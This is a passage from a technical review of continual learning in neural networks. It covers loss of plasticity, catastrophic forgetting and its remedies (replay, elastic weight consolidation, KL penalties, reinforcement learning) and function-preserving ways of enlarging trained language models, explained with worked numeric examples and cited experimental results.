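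The exponent is uncertain too. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues conclude that adding parameters brings diminishing returns, which is true only if the exponent is below 1. Their estimate is 0.83 with a standard error of 0.10, so the data do not firmly exclude 1. They support the formula by noting that its figure for 1 billion parameters fits what Springer and colleagues (2025) found in overtrained language models, meaning those trained on far more data than is compute-optimal for their size.

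The measured effect is small. The choice of language just before the Vietnamese test could change the result by about 2%, which was often enough to hide any loss of plasticity. To locate the onset of this loss more precisely, the team had to add tests only after languages that had a similar influence on learning Vietnamese. The onset is the point at which more training starts to make later learning slower instead of faster. A model doesn't immediately become a poor learner at that point. The 27-million-parameter model reached it after 80 billion tokens, but until about 320 billion it still learned Vietnamese faster than it had after the first cycle.

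According to Zyphra's summary of the work, *Plasticity Loss in Continual Learning*, the loss also generally appears late in training, beyond the compute-optimal amount (the amount that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget). A common rule puts that amount at 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the formula puts the onset of the loss for a 1-billion-parameter model at 1,800 tokens per parameter.

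Networks can become slower at learning even when their training data doesn't switch suddenly between languages. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also trained their three smallest models on a constant mixture of all eight languages, and each eventually became slower at learning Vietnamese. Ordinary pretraining could therefore have the same effect if it goes on long enough.

None of the usual indicators reliably tracked the decline in plasticity. In the 106-million-parameter model, average weight size fell for 12 cycles after the decline had begun. In the 53-million-parameter model, it rose while learning was still improving. More than 95% of the units in one layer of that model became nearly inactive, but the 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity without a similar increase in inactive units after the fifth cycle. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that select which earlier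 tokens to use, also changed. Some came to focus on very few tokens and others spread their attention almost evenly, but neither change consistently matched the decline.

Narrow training data may cause the problem much sooner. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trained existing language models further on about 100 million tokens from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. The longer the models trained on PubMed, the more slowly they learned mathematics, programming and general question answering, although they learned further PubMed text as well as before. Ren and colleagues traced part of the problem to the output layer, which turns a model's internal signals into a score for each token. Training corrections pass back through this layer to reach the rest of the network, and for unrelated tasks a shrinking share of each correction got through.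 Restoring the original output layer recovered some of the lost learning speed. This experiment does not separate plasticity from forgetting as cleanly as the Vietnamese test, because the models probably knew some mathematics and programming beforehand and may have lost part of it.

Developers may be able to reduce the problem by using stronger *weight decay* during pretraining. Weight decay, which is similar to L2 regularisation, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, and language models usually use a setting of 0.1. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different settings and then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. On reasoning tasks, the best setting was 1.0 for models pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter and 0.3 for those pretrained on 140. In the longer runs, the model with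 0.3 was worse than the one with 0.1 at the end of pretraining and overtook it only after fine-tuning. A developer who chooses a model by its pretraining score alone could pick one that is harder to improve later.

### Gradual change

Most plasticity experiments switch abruptly between tasks, which may exaggerate the problem. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* tests this by assigning random labels to images of digits and replacing the labels for each new task. A plain network's accuracy on its training images fell from 100% to the level of random guessing within 50 tasks.

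The paper then tests a gradual change, in which the old labels shift in steps to equal probabilities for every class, and then in steps to the new labels. Accuracy stayed almost perfect when each step covered 2% of the way. It declined with steps of 50%, but less than with an abrupt switch. A small language model that learned a series of ciphers also kept its plasticity when the training data shifted gradually from old examples to new ones.

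The paper's explanation is that a small change in the task moves the low point of the loss only slightly, so the weights can follow it. After a large change, the weights may end up somewhere from which gradient descent cannot reach a good solution. The paper proves a version of this, but the proof assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped around the low point and that each change only slightly stretches or rotates the loss surface, which may not be true of real changes of task.

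The result suggests that developers could lessen plasticity loss by phasing in new data and phasing out old data. This probably would not eliminate the problem for language models, since Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found a decline even when the data did not change. But that decline was slight and took tens of billions of tokens or more to appear, while the abrupt random-label tasks ruined a network in 50 rounds. Much of the severity in the older experiments may therefore come from changing tasks abruptly.

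### Predicting whether a network can still learn

In *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) prove that some common indicators can fail completely. They construct a small network whose hidden layer has an effective rank of n − 2 on n different inputs, or 98 out of a possible 100 for 100 inputs. The new task requires an answer of +1 for one input, −1 for another and 0 for the rest. The hidden units respond identically to the two inputs that need opposite answers, so the corrections for them cancel exactly. The weights leading to the output start at zero, so no correction reaches the earlier layer either. The gradient is therefore zero and the network never improves at any learning rate, whereas a sufficiently large random network can learn almost the whole task in one step. Effective rank doesn't reveal the problem because it doesn't depend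 on what the new task requires.

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that does, called *optimisation readiness*:

readiness = (‖g‖² / L) × ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)

Here g is the gradient on the new task, L is the current loss on it, and V is how much the gradient varies between batches. The first factor is high when the gradient is large relative to the loss, and the second when the gradient is consistent between batches. Wang and colleagues tested how well each indicator predicted which of two saved networks would learn more in the next step. On scrambled digits, readiness was accurate for 91% of pairs, effective rank for 86%, and the share of active units for only 35%, which is worse than chance. On a simpler regression task, readiness was accurate for 99% of pairs and the next best indicator for 77%.

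These networks had no more than 100 units per layer, so the measure needs testing on large models. It also requires labelled examples of the new task, which developers don't have when they are preparing for unknown future updates. *Local Redundancy* (2026) avoids this by measuring how well a network can memorise random labels. In tests on time-series data, choosing a pretrained network by this measure gave better results after further training than choosing the one with the lowest validation loss. Developers can also measure plasticity directly, as in the Vietnamese test, by training copies of an old and a recent checkpoint on the same new material and comparing how fast they learn.

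## What do networks forget when they are trained further?

A network that still learns well can forget what it learned earlier. Gradient descent on new data minimizes only the loss on those data, so if the old and new tasks rely on the same weight, training can move that weight to a value that no longer suits the old task.

A toy model with three weights, s, a and b, outputs s + a on task A and s + b on task B, so the tasks share s. The correct outputs are 2 for A and −1 for B. All the weights start at zero, and training on A alone raises s and a equally until both are 1. The model's output on A is now correct, but its output on B is 1.

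Training then switches to B. With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for both s and b equals the error, 1 − (−1) = 2. At a learning rate of 0.25, the first step lowers each of them by 0.5, and later steps bring them to s = 0 and b = −1. The model now gets B right, but its answer on A has dropped from 2 to 1, although a has not changed. The values s = 1 and b = −2 would have solved both tasks, but gradient descent did not reach them because the loss on B does not include the error on A.

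McCloskey and Cohen described the problem in 1989 as *catastrophic interference*. It is one side of the *stability–plasticity dilemma*, the tension between changing a network so that it learns and keeping it the same so that it remembers. The three-weight model shows that these aims need not conflict when the network has spare weights. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), Marek, Cho and colleagues likewise argue that a language model can learn without forgetting if the training loss includes something about the old data and the model has enough spare capacity.

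### Replay

Mixing in old data keeps the loss on old examples low while allowing every weight to change. In the three-weight model, training on A and B together leads to s = 1/3, a = 5/3 and b = −4/3. All three weights have changed, but the outputs for A and B are both correct.

Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, tested replay in continual pretraining. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of English, then 100 billion of French, then 100 billion of German. Replayed text made up 0%, 25% or 50% of each batch. The table shows the loss on unseen English text after the English stage and again after the German stage.

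| Parameters | No replay | 25% replay | 50% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 million | 3.60 → 4.70 | 3.20 → 4.03 | 3.00 → 3.60 |
| 560 million | 3.30 → 4.20 | 2.90 → 3.53 | 2.55 → 3.12 |
| 1 billion | 3.00 → 3.70 | 2.50 → 2.78 | 2.30 → 2.50 |
| 6 billion | 1.90 → 2.00 | 1.20 → 1.30 | 1.10 → 1.17 |

The models with replay were already better at English before they saw any French, probably because they had also replayed English text during the English stage. Comparing only the final losses would therefore overstate how much replay prevented forgetting. In the 560-million-parameter model, the English loss rose by 0.90 without replay, 0.63 with 25% replay and 0.57 with 50%. In the largest model, it rose by at most 0.10 in all three cases. *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models* similarly found that the smallest models forgot the most, although they also learned the most.

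Replay also requires extra computation. A 25% share increases the computation per new token by a third, and a 50% share doubles it. Abbes and colleagues conclude that a small share of replay is a better use of computation than a larger model, but that a large share is not.

For ordinary fine-tuning, the share can be much smaller. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. Across 1,500 runs, they varied the amount of new text from 300,000 to 30 million tokens and the share of old text from 0% to 5%. A share of 1% was enough to prevent most forgetting, and it hardly affected learning of the new text. They fitted this formula to the loss on pretraining data:

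loss after = loss before + A × D^β / ((1 + Bp) × N)^α + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of new tokens, and p is the share of old data. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each kind of text. Forgetting increases with the amount of new data and decreases with model size. Replaying old data has the same effect in the formula as making the model larger. For mathematical text, B is 9,135 and α is 0.74, so a 1% share of old data divides the middle term by (1 + 91.35)^0.74, or about 28. For Wikipedia, it divides the term by only about 2, but Wikipedia causes less forgetting to begin with because it resembles the pretraining data.

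In one run, the model had trained on only about 600,000 old tokens when it reached its best score on the new text. A developer who keeps even a small sample of the original data can therefore prevent much of the damage from a short fine-tuning run. The 1% rule may not hold for continual pretraining, since Abbes and colleagues' dataset for each new language was over 3,000 times as large as the largest dataset in this study.

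### Elastic weight consolidation

Some developers no longer have the old data when new data arrive. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, proposed storing information about the old weights instead. Their method, *elastic weight consolidation*, adds a penalty to the loss on the new task:

total loss = loss on B + Σ (λ/2) × F_i × (θ_i − θ*_i)²

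Here θ_i is the current value of a weight, θ*_i is its value at the end of task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring with stiffness F_i.

F_i comes from the *Fisher information*. To calculate it, the developer runs the old model on inputs from task A, finds how the log-probability of its outputs changes with the weight, and averages the square of that gradient. A high F_i means that a slight change in the weight would noticeably alter the model's outputs on task A, and zero means it would have no effect.

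In the three-weight model, F is 1 for s and a, and 0 for b, because b does not affect task A. Training on B can therefore move b to −2 without penalty while the spring returns s to 1, so the model solves both tasks. Equal springs would work badly. If λ and every F were 1, s would stop at 1/3 and b at −2/3, and the model would output 1.33 on A and −0.33 on B.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same difference on images of digits with scrambled pixels. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced forgetting of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly, whereas elastic weight consolidation let it learn the second while retaining the first. They also trained an agent on ten Atari games in turn, scoring each game from 0 to 1, with 1 as human level. With ordinary training, its total score across the games never reached 1, while with the penalty it learned several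 games. The agent also had a separate memory and a few separate weights for each game, so the penalty may not explain all of the improvement. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Loke, Quadri and colleagues, 2025), a replication on digit images, found that the penalty greatly reduced forgetting but made the network slightly worse at learning new tasks.

Elastic weight consolidation lets unimportant weights change freely, but it can restrict the others more than necessary. In the three-weight model, raising s by 1 while lowering a by 1 would not affect task A, but the method penalises both changes because it treats each weight separately.

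### Penalties on changes in output

Another kind of penalty holds the model's outputs steady instead of its weights. It usually measures change by the *KL divergence* between the old and new models' probabilities:

KL(old‖new) = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new)

If the old model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new one gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.37. It is zero when both models give the same probabilities. In the three-weight model, such a penalty on task A would keep s + a at 2, but s could fall to 0 if a rose to 2.

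The penalty needs inputs on which to compare the two models. Language models can generate these inputs, since they can produce text similar to their training data. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned a 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text and found that a KL penalty nearly eliminated forgetting, whether it used real pretraining text or text the model had generated. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, to write Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced passages that resembled web articles, research abstracts and program code. A KL penalty on these passages almost completely preserved the model's scores on science and general knowledge.

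A KL penalty on text from another model's training data worked equally well. Ordinary replay of that text, which trained the model to predict it, caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar text was new material for the model to learn, whereas the KL penalty only required the model's predictions to stay the same.

Neither kind of penalty can create spare capacity. In another experiment, Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to two small English models while penalising changes in their output. The model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. The overtrained model, pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other.

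The penalty's effect also depends on which inputs it is computed on. Reinforcement learning often includes a KL penalty, but computes it on inputs from the new task. In the three-weight model, this would hold s + b near its old value, which hinders learning B and does not directly protect A. Luo, Wang and colleagues found that such a penalty consistently reduced learning in vision-language models but did not consistently improve their final accuracy (*RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, 2026).

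### Separate weights

Developers can also freeze the old weights and train only new ones. The best-known version is *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million weights. The two thin matrices, at rank 16, have 131,072 weights in total, or 0.8% as many.

Removing the additions restores the old model exactly, but while they are in use they can change its answers to any input, including inputs from old tasks. In the mathematics experiment by Marek and colleagues, LoRA learned less than ordinary fine-tuning and forgot more. They used the same small learning rate for every method, which may have put LoRA at a disadvantage because it usually needs a higher rate. Keeping separate additions for each task avoids interference between tasks, but the system must then recognise which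 task it faces, and learning one task cannot improve another.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less?

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers from people or other models, while reinforcement learning trains it on answers it has generated itself, called *on-policy* data. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions or tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning left the older abilities almost unchanged, even without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy on the new task only by losing old abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

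Their explanation is that a task often has many good solutions, and reinforcement learning finds one close to what the model already does. They demonstrated this with a small network that had to name any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one. Suppose the network, shown an even digit, gives 4 a probability of 0.5, 8 a probability of 0.1 and 9 a probability of 0.4. Rewarding every even answer removes the 9 and keeps the ratio between the other two, giving 0.83 and 0.17. The KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old is then ln(1/0.6), or 0.51, which is the lowest possible for a network that is always right. Supervised labels that always give 8 are also correct, but training on them raises the divergence to ln(1/0.1), or 2.3.

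In this network, KL divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models it accounted for 71%. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise the divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This suggests that forgetting depends mainly on which answers the model learns from, rather than on the training algorithm. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found less forgetting with reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models, and attributed it to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty.

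Later results make the advantage look smaller. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) showed that supervised fine-tuning forgets far less with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. When they taught tool use to a 7-billion-parameter model, these settings reduced performance on the new task by 1.03 percentage points but preserved 9.27 points on older ones. They then compared supervised fine-tuning with *self-distillation*, an on-policy method in which a copy of the model, given the correct answer, guides the model's own attempts. They chose the settings for both methods using the sum of the gain on the new task and the change on old ones.

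| New task | Method | Gain on new task (points) | Loss on old tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Supervised | 34.6 | 1.4 |
| Science | Self-distillation | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Bar exam | Supervised | 23.3 | 9.9 |
| Bar exam | Self-distillation | 26.7 | 5.4 |

The methods were about equal on science, but self-distillation was clearly better on the bar exam and worked well over a wider range of learning rates. Shenfeld and colleagues had tried many settings too, so poor tuning may not fully explain why their supervised models did so much worse.

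Reinforcement learning can also cause a lot of forgetting. Luo and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model on five recent tasks in turn, including navigation, puzzles and financial charts. With supervised fine-tuning, average accuracy fell from 62.8% when measured just after each task to 40.3% at the end of the sequence. With GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, it fell from 59.3% to 48.5%, and with a newer one, GSPO, from 70.1% to 55.9%. They then penalised changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks, using past movement as an easily computed substitute for the Fisher information. With this penalty, average accuracy fell only from 69.7% to 67.3%.

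KL divergence on the new task is also a less reliable predictor of forgetting than the first results suggested. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that higher divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, although each comparison had only six data points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's circuits (groups of components that work together) but learned the new task more slowly. Some of reinforcement learning's apparent advantage may therefore come from changing the model less.

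Developers can also replay on-policy data. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) replays the model's own answers instead of the original ones. Trained on a sequence of tasks, a 7-billion-parameter model lost an average of 13.93 points on earlier tasks without replay, 2.29 with a 1% replay budget and 0.65 with 10%.

### Erased and hidden knowledge

A model can score lower on an old task after further training and still have the knowledge the task requires. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) distinguishes a model's underlying knowledge from its ability to apply that knowledge to a task. When only that ability is lost, brief training on a few old examples can restore performance. If the model also recovers many facts that those examples leave out, the facts must still have been stored in the weights, because the examples could not have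 taught them.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a language model facts about two groups of fictional people, A and B, and then trained it only on new people whose facts overlapped with those of group B. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered as training continued without any old examples, and then slowly declined.

They explain this with a simple model of memory. Facts about people share a common structure, so learning facts about new people shifts the internal signals for all of them in the same direction. Suppose the right answer to a question about group A scores 4, other answers typical of group A score 1, and answers typical of the new people score 0. If the shift adds 5 to every answer typical of the new people, those answers now score 5 and the network gets the question wrong, but the right answer still scores higher than the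 others typical of group A. Subtracting 5 from the shifted answers would restore the right answer.

The shift later shrinks because of the network's normalisation layers. These fix the overall size of a signal, so a large common shift makes the part that distinguishes one person from another small. The model needs that part to answer correctly about the new people, so further training reverses much of the shift and makes the old facts accessible again. Smaller changes to individual facts keep building up and cause the lasting decline.

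Palit and colleagues tested this explanation by altering trained models. Subtracting the common shift eliminated the collapse in a model trained on artificial data. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. But when the new facts overlapped with both groups, recall of both declined steadily instead of collapsing and recovering. The type of new data therefore affects how much of the forgetting can be reversed.

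Some of the forgetting measured in ordinary fine-tuning may also be of the hidden kind. Joshi and colleagues found that most losses occurred in tests that required the model to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution, while multiple-choice scores were fairly stable. The model may have kept the knowledge but become worse at producing a usable answer. Testing the same knowledge in both formats would help show whether this is what happened.

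### What averages hide

A network can forget some answers during further training even if its average score stays the same. Counting negative flips, the answers that go from right to wrong, detects this forgetting, but on multiple-choice tests it also counts lucky guesses that the network later gets wrong.

Suppose a model has learned the answers to 600 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses on the other 400. It guesses about 100 correctly, so it scores about 700. If further training changes its guesses but not what it has learned, about 75 of those 100 answers will become wrong and about 75 others will become right. The score stays about the same, but about 75 answers appear to have been forgotten. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) corrects for this using the number of options and the model's accuracy before and after training.

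Averaging over repeated training runs can also hide losses. If one run loses 10 points in mathematics and none in programming, and a second does the reverse, the average loss is 5 points in each subject, even though each model lost 10 points in one of them. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) therefore distinguishes the worst average result across abilities from the average of each run's worst result. The second figure is more useful to a developer who will release only one of the models.

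## Can a trained network be enlarged without changing what it does?

Developers can enlarge a trained network so that it gives exactly the same output as before for every input. Later training can still change those outputs. Some methods that lead to better final performance do not guarantee identical outputs even before that training begins.

Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, introduced this idea, *function-preserving growth*, to deep learning. They wanted to save time, since engineers usually try a series of designs and training each one from scratch could take up to a month. If f is the old network with weights θ, and g is the larger network with weights θ′, the requirement is

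f(x; θ) = g(x; θ′) for every input x

OpenAI's engineers later enlarged a game-playing system, OpenAI Five, with operations of this kind, which they called surgery.

### Adding units

To widen a layer, Chen and colleagues copy some of its units. Each copy gets the same incoming weights as the original, so the two always have the same activation (output value). The outgoing weights then have to shrink to compensate:

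new outgoing weight = old outgoing weight / number of identical units

Suppose a unit has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 4, so it contributes 3 × 4 = 12 to a unit in the next layer. Copying the unit and halving the outgoing weight gives two units that each contribute 3 × 2 = 6. The next layer still receives a total of 12, so the network's output stays the same.

Exact copies of a unit stay identical during training, as do any units that start out identical. Let e be the rate at which the loss rises with the next unit's total input. If each copy has an activation of 3 and an outgoing weight of 2, the gradient for its outgoing weight is the activation times e, or 3e. The gradient for an incoming weight is the input it carries times the outgoing weight times e, which is 2e for an input of 1. Both copies get the same corrections, so the pair can never do more than the single unit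 could.

Chen and colleagues therefore add a little noise to the copies, so the new network only approximately matches the old one. Training with dropout makes the noise unnecessary, because dropout also lets the copies diverge. Another solution is to give the copies unequal outgoing weights. With weights of 1 and 3, they contribute 3 + 9 = 12, so the output is exactly the same as before, but the gradients for their incoming weights are now e and 3e, so plain gradient descent moves the copies apart. A later method called LEMON adds a parameter to the split for this purpose, as Du, Luo and colleagues (2024) explain in *Stacking Your Transformers*.

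Chen and colleagues tested widening on an ImageNet classifier by training a version with 30% of the usual parameters in most layers, then widening it to the standard size. The widened network reached roughly its final accuracy after 3 million batches, while a network of the same size trained from scratch needed about 5 million. They recommend starting the enlarged network with about a tenth of the original learning rate.

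They also argue that any later change is guaranteed to improve the network, as long as each training step does. This is true of the average loss, but the network can still get some examples wrong that it previously got right (negative flips).

### Adding layers

A new layer can start as an *identity* layer, which passes its input on unchanged. This works with ReLU because the previous ReLU's outputs are zero or positive, and a second ReLU doesn't change them. It fails with the sigmoid, an older function that maps every signal to between 0 and 1, because a signal of 0.9 would come out as 0.71. Identity layers need no noise because they are not copies of other layers.

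Language models make exact deepening easier, because each block adds its result to its input instead of replacing it. A developer can insert a new block with a *gate*, a number α that scales the block's result B(x):

output = x + α × B(x)

With α = 0, the block has no effect. It can still learn because α gets a gradient, and the block's own weights start to change once α is no longer zero. The new units in continual backpropagation can learn for the same reason. Setting the block's last weights to zero instead of using a gate also preserves the output exactly.

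Copying whole trained layers, by contrast, changes the output. *Stacking* repeats the entire sequence, so layers 1-2-3 become 1-2-3-1-2-3, while *interposing* repeats each layer in place, giving 1-1-2-2-3-3. If a layer adds 0.5 to some signal, its copy adds roughly another 0.5, so later layers receive signals unlike those they were trained on. Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Sunk Costs* that copying layers lowered benchmark scores only slightly. They attribute this to normalising the signal before each block rather than after it, as modern language models commonly do, so that a duplicated pair gives results similar to those of one layer.

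### Turning one model into many experts

An ordinary, or *dense*, language model uses all its parameters for every token. A *mixture of experts* replaces part of each layer with several parallel networks, called experts, and a *router* that sends each token to only a few of them. This lets the model have many more parameters without a matching increase in computation per token.

Developers can build a mixture-of-experts model from a dense one by copying the relevant part of each layer into every expert, which is called *upcycling*. The output is unchanged if the weights that the router gives to the selected experts sum to one, as *Upcycling Language Models for Multiple Specialized Domains* (2026) explains. If the old layer gave 12 and the router picks two experts with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the new layer gives 8.4 + 3.6 = 12. The router can pick any two experts because they are all the same.

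The experts can also be smaller than the original layer. In an example from *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), developers cut a layer in half and duplicate each half to make four experts. They set up the router to always select one copy of each half, so the two together reproduce the original layer's output.

Identical experts have the same drawback as identical units. *Marco-MoE* (2026), a report on a family of multilingual models, notes that identical experts struggle to specialise because nothing distinguishes their gradients at the start. The report's method first builds an exact equivalent of the dense model, then replaces part of each expert with random weights to make the experts differ. This improves learning, but the enlarged model no longer exactly matches the dense one.

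| Enlargement | Outputs just afterwards |
|---|---|
| Copying units and dividing their outgoing weights | Identical, unless noise is added |
| Inserting identity layers | Identical with ReLU |
| Adding blocks with a zero gate or zero output weights | Identical |
| Stacking or interposing copies of trained layers | Changed |
| Copying a dense layer into identical experts | Identical if the routing weights sum to one |
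| Making the copied experts partly random | Changed |

### Exact growth followed by forgetting

Lok (2026), in *What Does Model Growth Really Add?*, enlarged a language model without changing its outputs, then trained it further. The original model had 12 layers and 253 million parameters, and had been trained on about 118 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. Lok added 36 blocks after the existing ones, each a copy of an old block behind a gate set to zero. The enlarged model had 48 layers and 857 million parameters. On a batch of unseen text, the largest difference between the two models' output scores was 0.00.

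Lok then trained the enlarged model on a new kind of text and measured how well it still predicted Wikipedia. The measure was *perplexity*, which is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 26 is equivalent to the uncertainty of an even choice among 26 tokens. Lok ran each of two training regimes three times.

| | Original weights frozen | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|
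| Weights that could change | New blocks and their gates | All |
| Replay of Wikipedia text | None | Some, share not reported |
| Other measures | None | Distillation from the original model, gradual opening of the gates, noise in the copied blocks |
| Perplexity on Wikipedia | 25.9 → 92–93 | 25.9 → 126–128 |

The larger rise, to about 127, therefore came from a regime in which every weight could change, even though it also used replay and distillation, which should have helped to preserve the old behaviour. Lok describes this regime as replay onto a conflicting objective and chose it deliberately as a case in which training destroys what the model had learned. It is not typical of replay, which worked well in the fine-tuning experiments by Bethune and colleagues. The two regimes also differ in several settings, so the comparison does not show which setting made the result worse.

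Enlarging the model did not directly cause any of the damage, because the outputs were identical until training resumed. It may have made the model more or less prone to forgetting later, but testing this would require training the original 12-layer model in the same way.

Freezing the old weights did not preserve the old answers either. The new blocks come after the old ones, so once their gates open they change the signals for every input, including Wikipedia text. With the old weights frozen, a developer could at least recover the original model exactly by setting all 36 gates back to zero, which would not work after training all the weights.

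Lok mainly wanted to know whether the added capacity survives training. Each of the 36 gates could change the model's output in a way that neither the other gates nor a large sample of changes to the old weights could. This was still true of all 36 after further training, even in models that had forgotten badly. In one sequence, Lok trained the new blocks on books and then on computer code, and perplexity on the books rose from 28 to between 437 and 481. Added capacity therefore doesn't protect old knowledge unless something in the training keeps new learning from overwriting it.

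An exact enlargement preserves what a network does only at the moment of growth, and later training can change it. A developer who trains the enlarged model therefore needs to test the trained model separately, as after any other fine-tuning.

### Protecting the old computation during training

Lee, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *SCALE*, tried to extend the guarantee into later training. They widen each layer of a language model and freeze all the original weights. The signals in the wider layer have an old part x and a new part u, and in simplified form the layer computes

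new x = W·x + C·u

new u = D·x + E·u

W holds the original weights, and C, D and E are new. If C starts at zero and stays frozen, u never affects x. The old part of the network then does the same calculation throughout training, however D and E change.

Even this does not guarantee that the model's answers stay the same, because each token's final score is the sum of a score from the old part and one from the new part. If the old part scores two tokens 5 and 4, and the new part adds 0 and 2, the totals are 5 and 6, so the second token now has the higher score.

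Lee and colleagues tested several versions by training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, on Korean web text without any English. The table shows average scores on five English benchmarks and three Korean ones.

| Method | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Before Korean training | 47.14 | 51.15 |
| Ordinary training of all weights | 42.79 | 57.21 |
| New layers that start with zero output (LLaMA Pro) | 44.55 | 55.81 |
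| SCALE, C frozen at zero | 46.09 | 53.14 |
| SCALE, C trained except in the lowest layers | 46.15 | 55.09 |
| SCALE, switching between the two for each token | 46.49 | 55.50 |

Freezing C at zero preserved most of the model's English ability but limited how much Korean it learned. On these tests, the versions that let C change in most layers did better at Korean and no worse at English. LLaMA Pro also starts with exactly the same output as the original model and freezes the old layers, but its internal signals for English changed abruptly after about 1,000 training steps.

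In a harder test, Lee and colleagues taught a small model facts about invented people and then trained it on new ones. With LLaMA Pro, accuracy on the old facts fell to about 15% within 200 steps. With the switching version of SCALE, accuracy stayed at 100% for 4,000 steps but had fallen to 36.9% by the end. This kind of protection can greatly delay forgetting without preventing it.

### Does exact growth produce a better model?

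Du and colleagues compared ways of enlarging a 400-million-parameter language model to 1.1 billion parameters. They trained the small model on 10 billion tokens and the large one on a further 97.5 billion, and counted the computation used for both. Stacking did best, even though it changes the model's outputs. A model trained from scratch needed 49% more computation to reach the same loss. Widening by exact copying gave no speed-up.

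Adding layers that initially contribute nothing also preserves the outputs, and it gave a speed-up of 46.6%, almost as much as stacking. In this comparison, whether the network gained layers or units mattered far more than whether its outputs stayed the same.

Du and colleagues then tested more directly whether exactness matters by mixing random weights into the new units of an exactly widened model. With 20% noise, average benchmark accuracy after training on 40 billion tokens was 0.41 points higher than without noise. A little noise also helped stacking slightly, but more than 20% made it much worse.

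Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, went further and abandoned preservation altogether. Their method, *shrink-zero-perturb*, adapts shrink-and-perturb to growth:

new weights = 0.4 × (old weights, padded with zeros to the larger size) + noise

They trained language models of 14 million to 1.2 billion parameters, widening them without adding layers. The method learned faster than training from scratch and reached a lower final loss, though the advantage varied with the amount of growth. It also consistently beat Net2Net in tests on models of up to 610 million parameters. Widening raised the loss at first, but the enlarged models in their comparison returned to the old model's loss within a few steps.

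Mallik and colleagues suggest that exact copying makes it hard for a network to move away from the function it inherited, because many of its units start out alike. Consistent with this, their Net2Net models had a lower effective rank (fewer distinct signals per layer). Shrinking the old weights reduces their influence, and the noise gives the new units a different starting point.

This is a good reason for developers who care only about final performance to stop insisting on exactness. Developers who need the enlarged model to behave like the old one have reason to be cautious, because a model can return to its old average loss and still give different answers. With exact growth, they at least know that every difference arose in later training. Shrink-zero-perturb doesn't give them a larger model that starts out matching the old one, because the larger model has to be retrained before it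 works.

### How much larger can the network become?

The *growth factor* is the enlarged network's parameter count divided by the original's. Mallik and colleagues found that starting from the old weights helps less as this factor rises, and that beyond some point, which they call the upper bound on the growth factor, training from scratch does at least as well.

To find the upper bound on the growth factor, Mallik and colleagues fix the size of the target model and the computation spent on it, then vary the size of the model it grows from. Suppose a target trained from scratch reaches a loss of 3.00. Growing it from a model half its size gives a loss of 2.95, a quarter of its size 2.97, and an eighth of its size 3.02. The best growth factor is then about 2, and the upper bound is between 4 and 8. They estimate the bound by fitting a curve through such results and finding where it rises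 back to the loss of the model trained from scratch.

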